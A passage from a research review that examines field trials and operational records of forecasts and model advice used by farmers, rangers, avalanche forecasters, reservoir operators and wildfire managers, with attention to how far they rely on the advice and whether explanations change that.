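In 2018, the tool recommended an average of 247 kg of nutrients per hectare to the price-range group, who had applied 99 kg before the trial. An increase of 15 kg closed about a tenth of that gap, and the yield increase closed about a tenth of the gap between the farmers' original yields and those the tool predicted. Net revenue rose by 14 per cent, or about $68 per hectare, on plots that averaged 0.8 hectares. This figure excludes the cost of training advisers and sending them to each farm.

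The estimated effect on fertiliser across the whole price-range group was 15.4 kg, or about 15 per cent, with a confidence interval of 3 to 28 kg. The article's discussion gives a larger effect of 26 kg, or 25 per cent, which matches the result for farmers who had been applying less than the recommended rate. VoxDev repeats the 25 per cent figure.

Lack of money seems to have been one obstacle. In 2018, only households in the richer half of the sample clearly increased their fertiliser use. Changes in timing and placement took more labour than cash, and farmers adopted them in the first year. Oyinbo and colleagues also cite a trial in Tanzania, where tailored recommendations raised fertiliser use and yields only when farmers also received a subsidy. In the Indian state of Bihar, recommendations based on soil tests had no effect on fertiliser rates, mainly because farmers lacked confidence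 in them. A better explanation might have helped there, but farmers in Tanzania would still have needed money for fertiliser.

The farmers reported their own fertiliser use and harvests, and people who have just received advice may exaggerate how closely they followed it. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with the control group than for the comparison between the two treatment groups, because an adviser visited both treatment groups with a detailed plan.

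### Forecasts of the monsoon in Telangana

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) studied a forecast of when the monsoon would reach Telangana, a state in southern India. An early monsoon means a longer growing season, so a farmer who expects one has reason to plant more land and more cotton. The forecast came from a statistical method developed at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and was available about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to change what they planted.

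The researchers randomly assigned 100 villages to an offer of the forecast, 100 to a control group and 50 to an offer of insurance against a late monsoon. Before the forecast, they asked each farmer to distribute ten beans among the two-week periods of the local calendar. A farmer who put five beans on mid-June gave the monsoon a 50 per cent chance of arriving then. After the forecast, they repeated the exercise to see how the farmers' beliefs had changed.

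Farmers in the forecast group learned that the method had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years, including each of the last ten. People need this kind of track record to calibrate their trust. But everyone who was offered the forecast also heard its track record, so the trial cannot show whether hearing it made a difference. The researchers also worked through ICRISAT, a crop research institute that farmers in the region already trusted.

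The forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon starting between 11 and 19 June. In the control group, farmers' expectations differed from the actual start date by about ten days on average. The forecast reduced this error by about two and a half days, or 26 per cent.

This resembles a weight of advice of about 0.26, although it is an average for the whole group, including farmers who did not take up the forecast. Such a weight would mean that farmers considered the forecast about a third as precise as their own expectations. Their plans changed noticeably, but that weight seems too cautious for a forecast with such a good record, especially as the onset date varies by about 20 days from year to year.

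The response depended on what farmers had expected. Burlig and colleagues divided them into three equal groups by prior belief and compared each group with control farmers who held similar beliefs. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives the changes in land. The investment index combines land planted, cash crops and spending on inputs, and effects on it are in standard deviations.

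| Prior belief | What the forecast implied | Land planted | Investment index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | A worse season than expected | −22% | −0.08 (*p* = 0.256) |
| Average monsoon | No news | No change | No change |
| Late monsoon | A better season than expected | +21% | +0.31 (*p* = 0.001) |

Farmers who had expected a late monsoon were also 36 per cent more likely to grow a cash crop. The reduction in the index among those who had expected an early monsoon was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two groups was very unlikely to be due to chance. Before the trial, the researchers had planned to divide farmers into two groups by their prior beliefs. They changed to three after finding that about 40 per cent of farmers had beliefs inside the forecast range. Other ways of dividing the farmers gave similar results.

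The average effect on the index across all three groups is only about 0.08, a quarter of the effect on farmers who had expected a late monsoon. A researcher who looked only at average investment could have concluded that the forecast hardly mattered. The same could happen in a test of explanations if some managers rely too much on a model and others too little. A good explanation would reduce reliance in the first group and increase it in the second, so the average change might be zero.

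### More investment is not always better

A larger investment is a better decision only if the expected benefit justifies the cost and the risk. A farmer who already applies enough nitrogen gains little from adding more. Oyinbo and colleagues cite field trials in China with farmers who had been applying a great deal of fertiliser. In those trials, Nutrient Expert reduced nutrient use by 36 kg per hectare while yields rose by 0.9 tonnes. Fertiliser sales would have been a misleading measure of success.

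The right amount also depends on how much loss a household can bear. In an invented example, 40,000 naira of fertiliser brings in 80,000 naira in three seasons out of four and nothing in the fourth. The farmer gains 40,000 in each good season and loses 40,000 in a bad one, so she gains an average of 20,000 per season. But if a bad season would force her to sell her only ox, at a further cost of 100,000, her average result is

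$$0.75 \times 40{,}000 - 0.25 \times 140{,}000 = -5{,}000.$$

Even if two farmers understand the same forecast perfectly, the one with savings should buy the fertiliser and the one without should not. The poorer Nigerian farmers who did not buy more fertiliser may have lacked the cash, or may have judged the risk correctly for their circumstances.

In Nigeria, higher net revenue in both years suggests that the average farmer in the price-range group made a better choice, at least financially. But two seasons cover only a small sample of possible prices and weather. Net revenue also doesn't account for the risk that farmers took on, so it cannot show that investing more was right for each of them.

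The results from Telangana are harder to judge. According to the researchers' theory, farmers who expected an early monsoon were right to cut back when they learned that the season would be worse than that. Yet they earned less from farming than control farmers with the same expectation. Floods in July complicated the comparison, but when Burlig and colleagues excluded flooded farms, the forecast still reduced these farmers' profits, by about $341 according to J-PAL. Their non-farm businesses may have earned about $80 more, but both estimates are imprecise.

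Burlig and colleagues measured overall welfare only for all farmers together. The forecast raised food consumption per person by 7 per cent and an index of economic wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations, and both effects were just statistically significant. This is decent evidence that the forecast helped farmers on average. The claim that cutting back was the better choice for those who had expected an early monsoon is still supported mainly by theory.

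### False alarms and lessons by telephone

In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) studied a telephone service that sent rainfall forecasts to more than 27,000 coffee growers in the Indian state of Karnataka. The forecasts covered the next few days and came from the ECMWF's ensemble, which a company adjusted for local conditions. Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, ran the service with India's Coffee Board.

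Farmers were 15 per cent less likely to answer a forecast call if the previous forecast had predicted rain that never came. They were also less likely to report having used the forecasts for recent decisions. The reaction was weaker among farmers who had received accurate forecasts early on, so first impressions mattered, as they had for LeClerc's students.

Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, since each error is evidence about the service. But the researchers also ran a game in which 1,212 coffee farmers chose between two forecasts, and players were less likely to choose the more accurate one after a predicted event had failed to occur. Their trust had become less well calibrated, because they were worse at telling good advice from bad.

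The researchers tested whether an explanation could prevent this. Among 391 villages that received forecasts with probabilities, they randomly selected some to receive extra calls on how to interpret them, while the rest received only the forecasts. The extra calls reduced the discouraging effect of false alarms, but they also reduced overall use of the service by 3 per cent and made farmers less likely to answer its calls with ordinary farming advice. Surendra and colleagues suspect that the farmers were tired of calls. Managers also have limited time, so a longer explanation, even if accurate and useful, may reduce the attention they give an agency.

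Among the trials described here, this one comes closest to randomising an explanation. However, the calls taught farmers what a probability means, not why the model predicted rain on a particular day, which a SHAP chart is meant to show. The main outcome was also whether farmers answered the phone, not whether they timed their spraying or harvesting better.

### AI forecasts and a chatbot

The Indian government has since sent forecasts from AI models to far more people than any of these trials included. PxD (2025), which led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers, reports that the forecasts reached 38 million farmers in 13 states during the 2025 monsoon. A 2024 pilot used conventional forecasts. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes text messages about total seasonal rainfall for 8.6 million farmers, and forecasts of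 the monsoon's arrival for another 850,000 in Telangana.

Farmers influenced what the AI models predicted. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) defines the start of the monsoon as the beginning of a wet spell not followed by a ten-day dry spell within 30 days. In focus groups, farmers said they did not generally regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, even when it met that definition. The designers therefore counted only dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala, where it first arrives in India. A forecast of earlier rain might have been correct by the original definition but would probably not have changed anyone's planting.

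*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) evaluates AI monsoon forecasts partly by their false alarms. If a farmer plants on a false alarm, the seeds may germinate long before there is enough rain to keep the crop alive. The paper notes that farmers with no savings might plant only when the probability of the monsoon's arrival is very high. No single threshold therefore suits every farmer, which is a good reason to send probabilities instead of an instruction to plant. Better scores on these measures do not show that farmers make better decisions, and no randomised evaluation of how the AI messages affected planting appears to be public yet.

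*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a planned trial in Nigeria that could provide direct evidence on uncertainty in AI advice. Two of the three investigators worked on the earlier fertiliser trial. The new trial will study 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages, divided into four groups of 60 villages and 420 households. All four groups have access to an AI chatbot in their own language through Telegram.

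| Group | Advice from the chatbot | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Fertiliser rate, type and timing, rainfall forecasts, and returns as single estimates | None |
| T1 | The same, with uncertainty in harvests and prices, returns under several scenarios, and guidance on profit that allows for risk | None |
| T2 | As in T1 | A short video about risk and the questions farmers can ask |
| T3 | As in T1 | An investment game with real payoffs, and encouragement to ask about the chances of different returns |

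The researchers will measure fertiliser investment, yields and profits, and farmers' trust in the advice, satisfaction and sense of control. They will also measure how much farmers use the chatbot and how well farmers understand risk. They submitted the registration on 15 June 2026, the last day of the planned intervention but well before the harvest in September and October. The registry lists the trial as ongoing until the end of 2027, with no results so far.

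Comparing T1 with T0 could settle whether farmers invest differently and earn more when AI advice includes uncertainty instead of single estimates. This comparison will extend the earlier trial by covering uncertain harvests as well as prices. The researchers will measure both trust and investment, so they can also check whether a message that raises one raises the other. Comparing T3 with T2 tests whether people learn more about risk by playing a game than by watching a video of similar length and content.

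T1 differs from T0 by adding both the spread of returns and guidance that takes risk into account. If T1 farmers invest more, they may have understood the spread or simply followed different guidance. Every group has the chatbot, so the trial cannot measure the benefit of AI advice compared with none. No two groups differ only in whether they receive the model's reasons for its advice.

### From smallholders to public agencies

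The farmers in these trials were natural-resource managers who made real choices and had local knowledge that online volunteers lack. Their results therefore strengthen the case that people can act on a well-designed forecast or uncertainty display. They are less useful for predicting how much an agency's decisions would change.

An uncertainty display would probably change decisions less in an agency than on a farm, because a reservoir operator may need approval or have to follow a fixed rule, while a smallholder can plant another field of cotton without asking a supervisor. On the other hand, many of the Nigerian farmers may have lacked the cash to follow the advice. An agency with a budget and trained staff might be able to act on information that a poor household could not use.

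A farmer who plants too early loses her own crop, while a reservoir operator's mistake can flood other people's houses. A price range suits the farmer's decision because the costs and benefits are both in naira. The operator has to weigh flood damage against irrigation, hydropower and fish, and she can't work out how to compare them from a range of possible inflows.

In the Nigerian and Telangana trials, advisers and survey staff from institutions the farmers knew also explained the information in person. A display on an agency's screen comes without that help. If the conversation made the Nigerian price range effective, adding three figures to a dashboard would have a smaller effect.

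Agencies could run their own trials, but few have enough reservoirs or parks to randomise them the way researchers randomise villages, so they could randomise decisions instead. A patrol commander might receive 40 recommended blocks a month, a random half with an explanation attached, and record her plan before and after seeing each recommendation. The agency could then compare her decisions with and without explanations, and would have 480 of them after a year. However, she might apply what she learned from one explanation to blocks without one, which would make the explanations look less useful than they were.

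## Working systems: ranger patrols, avalanche bulletins and reservoir releases

Wildlife agencies, avalanche services and dam operators record what their staff do, often over decades. These records cover real decisions by professionals, which few experiments study. But they rarely show what someone would have done without a model's advice, so researchers have to infer how much the advice changed decisions.

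### Why the first poaching model was readable

Before PAWS reached Cambodia, its developers worked with the Uganda Wildlife Authority in the Queen Elizabeth Protected Area, which covers about 2,500 square kilometres. One of their early models, CAPTURE, estimated where poachers would strike and how likely rangers were to find the evidence. Ford explains in *Real-World Evaluation and Deployment of Adversary Attack Prediction Models* why the team replaced it. CAPTURE sometimes predicted attacks in far too many places. It took hours to train on a high-performance computing cluster, so it was no use to rangers with limited computing power. An expert also had to consider eleven numbers at once to work out what the model implied about poachers' preferences.

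The team chose decision trees for CAPTURE's replacement, INTERCEPT. The trees predicted attacks better than CAPTURE, and a warden can read a tree as a series of questions about a place, such as how far it is from a road or how many animals live there. Ford says the relevant authorities would not have tested the system in the field if its model had not been interpretable.

If that is right, interpretability changed a real decision, though the decision was whether to allow a trial, not where to send a patrol. Ford does not describe any authority turning down an opaque model, so the claim is a developer's judgement of what the authorities wanted. INTERCEPT was also harder to read than a single tree, because it combined the predictions of several classifiers.

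In the first trial, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of nine square kilometres each. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares, and they recorded illegal activity at about ten times the historical average rate. Xu and colleagues later called the trial inconclusive because it had no control group. But the trial's success led the wildlife authority and the Wildlife Conservation Society to agree to a larger test, according to *Taking it for a Test Drive*, by Gholami, Ford and colleagues.

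The model in that larger test averaged the predictions of many trees, so nobody could have read it as a single tree. In the parts of the park with regular patrols and the most poaching, it then adjusted those predictions with a second model, which related poaching in each square to poaching nearby and in earlier years. Being readable may therefore help a model get a first trial, while good results matter more after that. But this is only one agency's history, and by then its staff also knew the developers, which may have mattered just as much.

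### Twenty-seven areas in Queen Elizabeth

Gholami and colleagues listed 544 possible patrol areas, each three by three kilometres. All were close to a ranger post, and none had been patrolled unusually heavily or lightly. They classed an area as high risk if the model predicted attacks in at least five of its nine squares. They selected 27 areas that did not overlap, and rangers walked about 452 kilometres in them over five months. The rangers did not know which areas had been classed as high risk.

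| | High predicted risk | Low predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 5 | 22 |
| Distance walked | 130 km | 322 km |
| Snare sightings | 15 | 4 |
| Sightings per 100 km | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Areas with any sightings | 2 | 3 |

For every kilometre they walked, rangers made about nine times as many sightings in the high-risk areas. (Gholami and colleagues also give a figure of twelve times, which matches the ratio of their rounded rates.)

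Most of this difference comes from one area. The mean and standard deviation reported for the five high-risk areas are possible only if one area had 12 sightings, another had 3 and the other three had none. Snares close together may be the work of the same poacher, so 12 sightings in one area are much weaker evidence than 12 sightings in different areas. Rangers found snares in 5 of the 27 areas, and two of those were high-risk areas. Five areas picked at random would include at least two with snares about 22 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but five high-risk areas are too few to establish how well the model worked.

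### Murchison Falls and Srepok

Xu and colleagues ran further tests in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park and in Srepok, this time with three classes of predicted risk. The table gives the number of one-kilometre squares that rangers patrolled and the number in which they found signs of poaching, such as snares, cartridges and slain animals.

| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
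| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

In both parks, the differences between the risk classes were statistically significant. But in Murchison Falls, rangers also walked further in the high-risk squares, and rangers who walk further find more. In the first test there, they walked about 4 kilometres in each high-risk square and 1.3 in each low-risk one. Over both Murchison Falls tests, they found signs in 8.6 squares per 100 kilometres walked in high-risk areas, 10.4 in medium-risk areas and 5.2 in low-risk areas. This calculation somewhat understates the model's performance, because a square counts only once however many signs it contains. The true difference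 between the risk classes probably lies between the results of the two ways of counting.

The Srepok results are stronger. In the first test there, rangers covered similar distances in all three classes (104, 111 and 84 kilometres) and found signs of poaching in 14, 5 and 0 squares respectively.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the Murchison Falls rangers walked further in high-risk areas because they already had a sense of where poachers went. This is reassuring about the predictions, but it limits how much they could change patrols, because even a very accurate model will redirect few patrols if a commander already sends most of them to the places it recommends.

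During the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the 200 or 300 they said they removed in an average month. The model may not explain the difference. The rangers also visited medium- and low-risk blocks at the researchers' request, and the total is not broken down by risk class. All the blocks were in the less-patrolled half of the sanctuary, where snares may have accumulated for years. Xu and colleagues found this kind of comparison with earlier months inadequate in the first Ugandan trial.

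### What rangers did not see

In all three parks, the researchers hid the risk classes from the rangers on patrol to avoid biasing the search. The rangers therefore could not choose whether to follow a prediction, with or without an explanation, so the tests measured the accuracy of the predictions, not the rangers' reliance on them.

The Murchison Falls rangers lacked the resources to reach every selected block. A simple log of which blocks they skipped, and why, would have recorded how closely they followed the researchers' requests.

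Xu and colleagues expect that seeing the predictions would let Srepok's rangers "confidently spend less time" in low-risk regions. This is plausible, but if rangers stop visiting an area because the model predicts low risk there, poachers may move in with no rangers around to record their snares. The next round of training data would then seem to confirm that the area is safe.

The uncertainty estimates did not reach the rangers either. In PAWS, the route planner uses them to lower a square's value (formula for *U*, first section), but in the field tests rangers went to selected blocks instead of following planned routes.

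An uncertainty map might not have given them much new information anyway. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of calculating uncertainty for Murchison Falls. With decision trees, the uncertainty had a correlation of 0.979 with the predicted risk, so a map of it would have looked almost identical to the risk map. With Gaussian processes, the correlation was only −0.198, so the map would have added information. Decision trees had helped get the first system into the field because people could read them, but a large collection of trees was a poor source of uncertainty displays.

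The planner could also help managers decide where to collect more data. Xu and colleagues compared plans that allowed for uncertainty with plans that ignored it. Where the two were almost equally good, reducing the uncertainty would not improve the patrols. Similarly, the fruit grower gains nothing from a better forecast if it doesn't change what she does.

### What rangers changed in the model

There is stronger evidence that rangers influenced the model than that it influenced them. Many rivers in Srepok are impassable in the wet season and dry up later, so the places that rangers and poachers can reach change during the year. After rangers explained this, the researchers split the data by season and built separate models for the rainy and dry seasons. These models predicted higher risk in the north during the dry season and in the south during the rainy season.

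The rangers immediately liked this result because it matched their experience. Their approval is a sign of stated trust, but not independent evidence that the new model was more accurate, since people also welcome predictions that confirm their mistakes. The seasonal change still illustrates how local knowledge can improve advice without an explanation of each prediction.

### A second opinion on avalanches

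The Swiss avalanche service, part of the WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research (SLF), has used machine-learning models for longer than the poaching field tests lasted, and its forecasters see the models' predictions. Every winter day the service publishes a bulletin that rates the avalanche danger in each part of the Swiss Alps from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). Skiers use the bulletin to plan trips, and local authorities use it to decide when to protect roads and villages.

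According to Swissinfo's *Avalanche forecasters train AI to help predict risks*, three experts usually spend the morning examining the weather and snow data independently, then write the avalanche forecast in the afternoon. Frank Techel, an SLF forecaster and researcher, told PowderGuide that until a few years ago forecasters worked with the day's observations and measurements and a weather forecast for the next day, and rarely used the existing snowpack simulation.

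Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model*, describe the model that now recommends a danger level. It is a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees whose outputs it averages. The researchers trained it on 20 years of weather data, snowpack simulations and danger levels. It gives a probability for each level from 1 to 4, with level 5 counted as 4, and the forecasters can also see a single expected value:

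$$E = 1P_1 + 2P_2 + 3P_3 + 4P_4.$$

If the model gives level 3 a probability of 0.4 and level 4 a probability of 0.6, the expected value is 3.6.

The researchers had trained one version on the danger levels that the service had published, and it learned the forecasters' habit of erring on the side of caution. They had trained a second version on levels that experts had checked afterwards. The forecasters chose to test the second, so they preferred advice that did not simply reproduce their own caution.

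The model entered the service gradually:

- In the winter of 2020–21 it made live predictions, but only one member of the warning team looked at them, and not to prepare the bulletin.
- From 2021–22 all the forecasters could consult it.
- In 2023–24, according to a press text on the science news service idw, the model was "sitting at the table" for the first time when staff set danger levels.

In that third stage, software that enters the model's forecast beside the staff's own drafts was still being tested. Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE*, call this software the "virtual forecaster".

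### Agreement with forecasters, and accuracy

During the first winter, the model's danger level matched the bulletin's 70 per cent of the time in the places where the bulletin's level applied. When they differed, the model's was usually one level lower.

Agreement with the bulletin does not prove that the model is accurate, because the bulletin can also be wrong. In February 2021, the model's expected danger level for Davos fell from 3 to 1.5, while the level in the bulletin fell much more slowly. The forecasters were worried about a persistent weak layer, a fragile layer buried in old snow that can collapse long after the last storm. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two cannot show whether the model underestimated the danger or the forecasters were too cautious.

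The model's probabilities gave forecasters some guidance about when to doubt it. When its prediction matched the bulletin, the predicted danger level had an average probability of 0.55 to 0.69. When its prediction differed, the averages were all below 0.6, and the bulletin's level usually had the second-highest probability. Forecasters could use these figures to adjust their trust in the model from day to day, but the researchers did not test whether anyone did.

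Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025), in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?*, measured the accuracy of forecasts against three winters of avalanche records, which included 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 triggered by people. To find how often each forecast occurred when there was no avalanche, they chose 709 reference points across the mountains. For each forecast level, they divided the number of avalanches by the number of reference cases. If two consecutive levels each had 3,000 reference cases, with 30 avalanches at the first and 66 at the second, the ratio would rise by a factor of 2.2. A larger factor means that the forecast is better at separating dangerous conditions from safe ones.

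| Forecast | Typical rise per step, natural avalanches | Typical rise per step, human-triggered avalanches |
|---|---|---|
| Published bulletin | 2.20 to 2.26 | 1.53 to 1.67 |
| Danger-level model and snow instability model | 2.0 and 1.63 | 1.46 to 1.48 |
| Natural-avalanche model | 2.07 | Not applicable |

Each step is about a third of a danger level. The bulletin had a small lead, which was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the natural-avalanche model. But its forecasters had seen the models' predictions and also knew about recent avalanches and field observations, which the models lacked. Techel and colleagues have no comparable forecasts made by people without the models, so their results cannot show whether the models improved the bulletin, had no effect or made it slightly worse.

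If the model's advice is almost as good as the bulletin, overruling it helps only if the forecaster is good at telling when it is wrong. Forecasters may well be good at this when there is a persistent weak layer, because the model performed worse in regions where the bulletin often mentioned one, and forecasters have information about these layers that the model lacks.

A warning can also change the outcome used to judge it, so a successful warning can look like a false alarm. The number of human-triggered avalanches relative to the reference cases rose with the bulletin's danger level but fell at level 4. Techel and colleagues think this was because skiers had read the bulletin and stayed away. The models' own predictions were not public, so skiers could not respond to them directly.

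### What SHAP found in one month of snow

Pérez-Guillén and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the model's predictions from the first winter. The amount of new snow over the previous three and seven days was among the most important inputs for every danger level. The simulated strength of the snowpack mattered less, which helps explain why the model did worse with persistent weak layers.

Their detailed example is from March 2021 at Weissfluhjoch, above Davos. The bulletin rose to level 4 in the middle of the month, but the danger-level model's forecast stayed lower. A chart of the model's inputs and their SHAP values helped explain the difference. The three-day snowfall total was 59 centimetres, but the forecasts for the three days added up to only 40. The total included measured snow, while the daily figures came from a weather model that had predicted too little. When the researchers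 ran the danger-level model on measured weather instead, its forecast came closer to level 4.

A forecaster could have made this check on the day, without knowing whether an avalanche would happen. She needed to know only that two snowfall figures disagreed and that new snow had a large influence on the prediction. She could then have raised the danger level for a good reason. The snowfall figures alone would have exposed the error, but SHAP showed that it mattered to the prediction.

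Later that month the bulletin stayed at level 3 because of a persistent weak layer, while the model's expected value fell from 2.3 to 2.0. The chart showed that simulated snowpack weakness had little influence on the model's output compared with snowfall. A forecaster who knew about the layer would have had a good reason not to lower the danger level when the model's value fell.

These are among the most convincing examples of how a SHAP chart might help a professional, because she could combine it with a measurement or her own knowledge. But the researchers worked them out afterwards, and the forecasters did not use the charts in the trial. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues describe SHAP as potentially valuable for daily forecasting and suggest using it to train new staff. Training would need some care because the model learned from previous forecasters' danger levels. Its snowfall thresholds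 therefore partly reflect their judgement, and a trainee might mistake them for physical facts about snow.

### Looking for changes in the bulletin

The forecasters called the models a "valuable and unbiased second opinion" in *Data-Driven Models Used in Operational Avalanche Forecasting in Switzerland* (van Herwijnen, Mayer and colleagues, 2023). They considered the danger-level model about as good as their own assessments, and the models of snow instability and wet-snow avalanches as good or better. They found the models most useful for spotting patterns across regions and over time. One forecaster told idw that the model is sometimes clearly wrong, but that forecasters are sometimes wrong too.

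These accounts are evidence of stated trust, but they don't show how often forecasters changed a danger level after looking at the model. None of the SLF papers compares bulletins from before and after staff gained access to it. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues left out all winters after 2020–21 because the model might have influenced the bulletin by then. This was sensible for evaluating the model, but it excluded the winters in which an influence could have appeared.

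Researchers could test the model's influence by checking whether the bulletin agreed with it more often once everyone could consult it, but they would need to account for the weather, which also affects agreement. In an earlier evaluation, the model's predictions for flat ground matched the bulletin 72 per cent of the time. In 2020–21 they matched 66 per cent of the time, mainly because there were fewer predictions of level 1, on which the model and the forecasters usually agree. This six-point fall occurred without the model influencing the bulletin. A rise of similar size in later winters would therefore be weak evidence of influence unless researchers compared days with similar snow conditions.

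Winkler and colleagues report that in 2023–24 the model's danger level was within one step (a third of a level) of the bulletin's in 88 per cent of cases. Two human forecasters agree that closely in 95 per cent of cases. But forecasters could see the model's predictions that winter, so the 88 per cent may include cases in which they had moved their ratings towards the model's.

Their new software could provide a much better measure. Each forecaster drafts a danger level without seeing colleagues' drafts, and the software averages these drafts with the model's level as a starting point for discussion. Suppose two forecasters choose the middle of level 3, which counts as 3.00, and the model gives the middle of level 2. The average is 2.67, or "3 minus". Whether the forecasters then publish 3 minus or return to 3 shows whether they accepted the model's influence. The model's level has the same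 weight as each forecaster's draft, so it contributes a third of the starting value when there are two forecasters and a quarter when there are three.

That is almost the procedure for measuring the weight of advice, which uses a first estimate, a recommendation and a final choice. But a forecaster may look at the model before writing her draft, in which case her first estimate already reflects its advice. The average may also influence the final choice because it is convenient, even if nobody trusts the model more. Forecasters can exclude the model's draft when they think it is wrong, for example when rain has reached the weather stations, so a record of those exclusions would also be useful.

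### Reading a reservoir operator's mind from her releases

Reservoir operators keep long numerical records. In California's Sierra Nevada, for example, researchers can compare each spring's releases with the snowmelt forecasts available at the time. Unlike the players in the reservoir games, these operators could lose real water or put towns at risk.

The method compares years that were alike except for the forecast. In an invented example, a reservoir holds 600 units of water on 1 April in two years, and 90 units flow in during the month both times. The forecast for the rest of the season was 300 units in the first year and 400 in the second. If the operator released 70 units in the first April and 100 in the second, she probably responded to the forecast, because the observed storage and inflow were the same.

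No two years match this neatly, so researchers can use a regression, which estimates the separate influence of several factors:

$$R = a + bS + cQ + dM + eW.$$

Here *R* is the month's release, *S* the water in storage, *Q* the recent inflow, *M* the median forecast and *W* the distance from the median to a high forecast, such as the volume with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. An operator who waits for the water to arrive has a large *c* and a *d* close to zero. The last number, *e*, measures her response to uncertainty. If *e* is 0.3, she releases an extra 30 units when the high forecast moves 100 units further above the median, which suggests she is making room for an unlikely flood. A negative *e* means she holds back more water when the forecast is uncertain, perhaps because she worries more about running short.

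Flood rules can produce the same pattern. Suppose the same reservoir has a capacity of 1,000 units, and the rules require 200 to be empty on 1 April. An operator with 850 units in storage must release 50 even if she has never looked at a forecast. Storage and forecasts both tend to be high in wet years, so her releases will appear to follow the forecast. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying only the months when storage was well below the limit, but this excludes the wettest years, when her decisions mattered most.

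The problem is worse if the rule uses the forecast. The guidelines for Lakes Powell and Mead, for example, tie decisions to the median forecast. A researcher studying such a reservoir would find that decisions rely heavily on the median and respond little to uncertainty, but this would reflect the choices of the people who wrote the guidelines. The operator might privately distrust the forecast or worry a great deal about its upper tail.

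The reservoir manager may also have her own information about the snow, or release less because farmers need less irrigation water in a wet spring. If the regression omits these factors, its estimate of the forecast's influence will include theirs. The sample is also small, since thirty years of data provide only 30 Aprils for each reservoir. Adding neighbouring reservoirs helps less than it seems to because they share the same wet and dry years.

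Even perfect estimates of *d* and *e* would concern the forecast's numbers, not how they were explained. The records contain the agency's published forecast, but not which chart the operator opened or whether she read it. Many of the older forecasts also came from regression models, not machine learning. A display change that reached some basins several years before others could provide better evidence. Researchers could check whether releases changed first in those basins, as long as the forecasts did not improve at the same time.

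### How close each record comes to measuring reliance

The patrol tests provide the best evidence about predictions, but because the rangers never saw those predictions, the tests provide the least evidence about reliance. The agency that approved INTERCEPT's first trial may have relied on the model because it was readable, but the only evidence for this is the developers' account. Reservoir releases can show whether an operator's decisions change with a forecast, although a flood rule may explain the change. The Swiss drafts come closest to a direct measure of reliance, since they could record each forecaster's judgment before the group agreed on a danger level.

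None of these records isolates the effect of an explanation, because nobody gave comparable managers the same advice with and without one. The Swiss case shows that a service can adopt a model without a readable account of how it works. Its forecasters had maps and time series of predictions, and several winters to compare them with their own assessments. INTERCEPT's developers believed that they could not have started without interpretability. The two cases may be compatible, since a service that can watch a model for three winters has less need to understand it in advance than a wildlife authority that must send rangers out on the model's first prediction.

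SLF could test explanations without changing its routine much. On randomly chosen days, the software could add a SHAP chart to the model's draft after the forecasters had submitted their own drafts. Researchers could then compare how far the final danger level moved towards the model's on days with and without the chart. They would also need to check the results against recorded avalanches, because a chart that made forecasters follow the model more often would be harmful if it did so mainly when the snow had a weak layer.

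## Interviews with users of wildfire and weather tools

Logs of patrols or water releases rarely record why someone ignored a prediction. Researchers have asked American wildfire managers and weather forecasters this question in long interviews. Their answers are opinions and memories, but they reveal pressures that an experiment with volunteers would miss.

### The maps behind a fire line

When a fire in a US national forest becomes too large for the first crews, a Forest Service official called a line officer approves the overall strategy. An incident management team, led by an incident commander, plans and runs the response. In 2016 the Forest Service created Risk Management Assistance (RMA) to help line officers and these teams. During the 2017 and 2018 fire seasons, RMA sent experienced line officers and analysts to large fires. It later moved online, and since 2020 its main product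 has been a public dashboard of maps and other analyses.

Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management*, list the tools that managers commonly use.

| Tool | What it shows | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Potential Control Locations | Where a fire is likely to stop | Machine learning from places where crews contained past fires |
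| Suppression Difficulty Index | Where crews can work more safely and easily | Models of fire behaviour, terrain, access and the speed of building a line |
| Snag hazard | Where dead standing trees threaten crews | Estimates of the number and height of dead trees |
| Ground evacuation time | Hours needed to reach a hospital | Estimates of travel time from each point |
| Potential Operational Delineations (PODs) | Areas bounded by roads, ridges or rivers that could hold a fire | Local staff and partners draw them before the season, using their own knowledge and the first two maps |
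| Season-ending analysis | When the fire season usually ends | Past weather and fire perimeters |
| Quantitative Wildfire Risk Assessment | Which homes, water supplies and other assets a fire could harm | Fire models combined with local expertise |

Potential Control Locations is the only tool in the list that Beeton and colleagues describe as machine learning. A manager who says she trusts the RMA dashboard may be thinking of its evacuation times, so her praise is only indirect evidence about machine-learning advice.

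The control-location and suppression-difficulty maps assume fixed fire conditions, regardless of the day's weather. After a cool, damp night, crews may be able to hold a line that the map shows as hopeless. A manager needs to know this to decide how much to rely on the map.

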